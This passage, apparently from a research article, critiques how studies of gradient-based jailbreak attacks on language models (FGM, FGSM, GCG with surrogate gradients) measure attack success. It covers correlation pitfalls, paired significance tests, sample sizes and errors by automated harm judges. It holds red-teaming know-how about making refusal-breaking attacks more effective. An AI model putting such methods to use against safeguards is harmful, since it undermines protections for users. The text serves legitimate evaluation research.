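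When the aim is to rank surrogates, each surrogate counts as one observation, however many prompts it attacks. More prompts make each surrogate's ASR estimate more precise, but two surrogates still give only one comparison per benchmark, and random guessing would pick the winner half the time. If the true correlation between cosine similarity and ASR were 0.5, a researcher would need about 29 surrogates for an 80% chance of detecting it.

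A measure used to choose settings should be judged by how much attack success the researcher loses by following it. In the FGM comparison by Ciosek and colleagues on Qwen2.5-3B, picking the predictor with the higher cosine would have lost eight percentage points of ASR on HarmBench and none on JailbreakBench. Cosine similarity at the starting point can't guide the choice of step length or number of steps, because it is the same whatever their values.

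Pooling results from different models can hide a relationship or create a false one. In this invented example, three surrogates attack two models.

| Surrogate | Cosine on model A | ASR on model A | Cosine on model B | ASR on model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 30% | 0.40 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 36% | 0.45 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 42% | 0.50 | 16% |

Within each model, the correlation between cosine similarity and ASR is exactly 1. Across all six results it is −0.75, because model A is easier to attack but its gradients are harder to approximate. Cosine similarity would therefore reliably identify the best surrogate for either model, but it would be misleading about which model is more vulnerable. Pooling could also produce a positive correlation when cosine similarity doesn't predict ASR within either model, if the more vulnerable model's gradients were easier to approximate.

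Miller and Vosoughi's pooled regression deals with only part of this problem. It has a constant for each surrogate design but none for each target, although attacks from ResNet-18 worked less well on GoogLeNet than on the other four targets. Such differences could distort its estimate of how much similarity matters. Miller and Vosoughi added the square of similarity only after a simpler regression left nonlinear errors, so plotting the results is worthwhile before relying on a single correlation.

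### Covering a wide range of cosines

The four cosines that Ciosek and colleagues report for their FGM comparison range from 0.33 to 0.43. Such a narrow range weakens a correlation even if the underlying relationship is strong. Suppose cosine and attack success rate have a correlation of 0.8 across surrogates whose cosines have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the standard deviation were 0.04, about the spread of those four values, the same straight-line relationship with the same scatter would give a correlation of only 0.26.

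A researcher can construct surrogates with any desired cosine. Let u be the true gradient scaled to length 1, and let n be a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to it. Then

ĝ = c · u + √(1 − c²) · n

has a cosine of exactly c with the true gradient. Running the attack with c at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would show how ASR changes over the whole range. Both vectors have the same length, so the result doesn't depend on the units of the score, as it does when the researcher mixes unscaled gradients.

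A second test varies n, which can be either a random direction or the error of a real predictor (the part of its predicted gradient that is perpendicular to the true one). At c = 0.4, the two resulting surrogates have the same cosine similarity to the true gradient, and an FGM step along either has the same first-order gain. If one still succeeded much more often, the cause would have to be something that cosine similarity doesn't measure, such as a direction that weakens refusals on many prompts.

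For FGSM, the researcher should plot attack success rate (ASR) against the cosine between the true gradient and the sign step, because this cosine can differ between surrogates whose gradients have the same cosine similarity c to the true gradient.

### Separating the measure from the settings

Surrogates with different cosines often differ in other ways too. To find their best predictor, Ciosek and colleagues tried six layers, six numbers of extra training steps and up to five ways of weighting those steps, 156 combinations in all. A correlation between cosine and attack success across such a search would be hard to interpret, because changing the layer changes the cosine but may also change which coordinates and tokens the predictor gets wrong. A researcher could compare predictors within each layer, or give each layer its own constant in a regression. Results with different step lengths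 need the same treatment.

Settings that suit one attack may also be poor for another. Ciosek and colleagues first chose the layer and training steps at a step size of 0.005, which is in the range they used for FGSM, and kept those choices while tuning everything else. They therefore gave FGM its own step length but used a predictor chosen for a different kind of step.

Whether a predicted gradient beats the true one can depend on the settings used to fit the predictor. In the comparison of two predictors, FGM attacks on Qwen2.5-3B using the predictor trained on HarmBench succeeded about twice as often on HarmBench prompts as those using the true gradient. In a separate experiment by Ciosek and colleagues that compared FGSM, FGM and PGD, FGM attacks using a predictor also trained on HarmBench succeeded on only 3.4% of the same 294 prompts, compared with 6.1% for the true gradient. The true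 gradient's rate was the same in both experiments, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers fitted the predictor.

Choosing settings by successful attacks per second, as they did, could also favour a fast predictor over a more successful one. To compare gradient quality, a researcher should tune each gradient for ASR and show the results at several step lengths. Tuning should use separate prompts, as theirs did, because a setting picked on the test prompts may have done well on them by chance.

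### Testing the difference between two success rates

On HarmBench, the predictor trained on JailbreakBench succeeded on 61 of 294 prompts and the one trained on HarmBench on 37. If these were results from two independent groups of prompts, the usual test would divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (0.207 − 0.126) / 0.031 ≈ 2.7.

A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the predictors were equally good.

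But both predictors attacked the same prompts, so a paired test is more appropriate. Prompts that are easy or hard for both don't show which predictor is better, so McNemar's test compares the number that fell only to the first, b, with the number that fell only to the second, c:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

This requires the verdict for each prompt under each predictor, but the published results give only the totals. The totals fix b − c at 24 and limit b + c. If every prompt that was a success under the HarmBench predictor was also a success under the other one, b + c is 24 and z is 4.9. If no prompt was a success under both, b + c is 98 and z is 2.4. Even then, the p-value is about 0.02, so the difference is statistically significant however much the successes overlap.

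The test shows that these two fitted predictors differ, but not that JailbreakBench is generally the better source of training prompts. Showing that would require fitting each kind of predictor several times, on different samples of prompts.

On JailbreakBench, the predicted gradient succeeded on 11 of 50 prompts and the true gradient on four. Treating these results as independent groups gives z ≈ 1.96, which is at the conventional 5% threshold. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for such small numbers, gives p ≈ 0.09. The result of an exact paired test depends on how many successes the two gradients share. It gives p ≈ 0.016 if the predicted gradient also succeeded on all four prompts where the true gradient did, and p ≈ 0.12 if it succeeded on none of them. The p-value is below 0.05 only if they share at least three.

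Many comparisons of surrogates involve smaller differences. Suppose attacks built on one surrogate succeed on 10% of prompts and attacks built on another succeed on 15%, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Testing the surrogates on separate sets of prompts requires about 690 prompts for each. If both are tested on the same prompts, the number needed depends on how often one attack succeeds where the other fails.

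| Share of prompts on which only one surrogate succeeds | Prompts needed for a paired test |
|---|---|
| 5% (the lowest possible) | about 155 |
| 10% | about 310 |
| 22% (outcomes unrelated) | about 690 |

HarmBench's 294 prompts would be enough to compare two surrogates only if both mostly succeeded on the same prompts. JailbreakBench's 50 prompts are too few even then. If the surrogates' outcomes were unrelated and the base success rate were 10%, a comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 22 percentage points or more with 50 prompts, and about eight or more with 294. A null result on JailbreakBench therefore can't show that two surrogates are equally good.

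### Allowing for the judge's errors

These calculations treat every verdict as correct. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's errors change the expected result:

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures that it accepts. If the error rates are the same for two surrogates, the measured gap between their ASRs is, on average, the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 5%, for example, a real difference of ten points appears as eight. The ranking stays the same on average, but detecting the difference takes more prompts.

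Judge error rates that differ between attacks are a bigger problem, because they can make equally successful attacks appear to differ. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But its true and false positive rates are 90% and 30% for one system and 76% and 16% for the other, so the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. The judge's overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a comparison is fair.

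False positives matter most when few attacks succeed. If α is 10%, raising the FPR from 2% to 8% adds 5.4 points to the expected ASR, more than the five-point difference in the sample-size example. A surrogate that made the model's replies more garbled could therefore raise the measured ASR without breaking more refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that this already happens with nonsensical suffixes, which may produce confused replies that judges mistake for successes. The rate of missed successes can also vary. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that the share of harmful replies a judge missed could rise by up to 24 percentage points when features such as the reply's style changed.

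*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels for replies to HarmBench requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for every attack and model, the judges were only slightly better than chance on average. For unmodified requests, HarmBench's own judge was 45% accurate on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate on those from a larger Gemma model. However, the human labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so these accuracies are probably lower than they would be on all the replies from an attack.

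The human labels still show that false positives can be common. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled replies as harmful, although it prints the corresponding percentages the wrong way round. The paper corrects each ASR by multiplying it by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people confirmed. In one comparison, this moved an attack that tries many variants of a prompt from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction removes false positives but can't restore successes that the judge missed. A researcher who knows both error rates can solve the formula above for the true rate instead:

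α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The judge's error rates have to come from human labels of replies to the same attack on the same model, including replies it rejected.

Some judges count almost no attacks as successful. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight language models the same 900 replies and grading instructions, and the share they labelled as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900 replies, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none as compliant, and it labelled most of the compliant ones as evasive. It still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the set because most replies were clear refusals. With a judge like this, every surrogate would have an ASR near zero, and no similarity measure could predict the differences between them.

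Counting the verdicts in each category would reveal this failure without human labels, but it wouldn't show which of the remaining judges is right. Bin Safi's reference judge was itself a language model. On samples from the two sets, human annotators found compliance rates of 27% and 28%, while the reference judge found 17% and 15%.

Even judges that broadly agree can differ enough to affect a small test. *PandaGuard* (2025) found agreement of only 0.07 to 0.13 between a rule-based judge and several language models, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the language models was moderate. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded about 3,150 replies from one model, and the shares they called unsafe differed by 1.9 percentage points.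 They may have disagreed on many more replies, since disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

A shift of that size is one prompt out of JailbreakBench's 50. If the judge had rejected one of the predicted gradient's 11 successes, the p-value from Fisher's test would have risen from 0.09 to 0.15. The success rates being compared, 22% and 8%, are the same in the first and revised versions of the paper by Ciosek and colleagues. But the paper's bootstrap intervals resample prompts and keep each verdict fixed, so they leave out any uncertainty about the judge.

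Human checkers can concentrate on the prompts where the two surrogates received different verdicts, because only these affect a paired test. They shouldn't know which surrogate produced which reply. They should also read some replies from prompts with matching verdicts, since the judge may have wrongly given both surrogates the same verdict.

The test should also sample the same number of replies per prompt for both surrogates. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 replies. When they sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unmodified requests from Llama-2-7B at a very high randomness setting, 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. An attack that gets several tries should therefore be compared with unmodified requests that get the same number of tries.

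### A checklist for future tests

A researcher who wants to know whether a similarity measure predicts attack success should:

- Decide in advance whether the measure is meant to predict prompts, surrogates or settings, and report each model separately.
- Scale gradients to equal length before mixing them, at every token if the cosines are per token, and report the cosine of each mixture as well as its weight.
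- Compute the cosine between the true gradient and the step the attack actually takes, and repeat this at each step of a longer attack.
- Measure the score before and after the perturbation.
- Run the same attack with the true gradient and with a random direction, at several step lengths.
- For GCG, report shortlist recall against measured losses and include a search with random proposals.
- Name the exact judge, use the same number of replies per prompt for every surrogate, and publish the count of each kind of verdict.
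- Report the judged ASR with a 95% interval and publish the verdict for every prompt, so that others can run a paired test.
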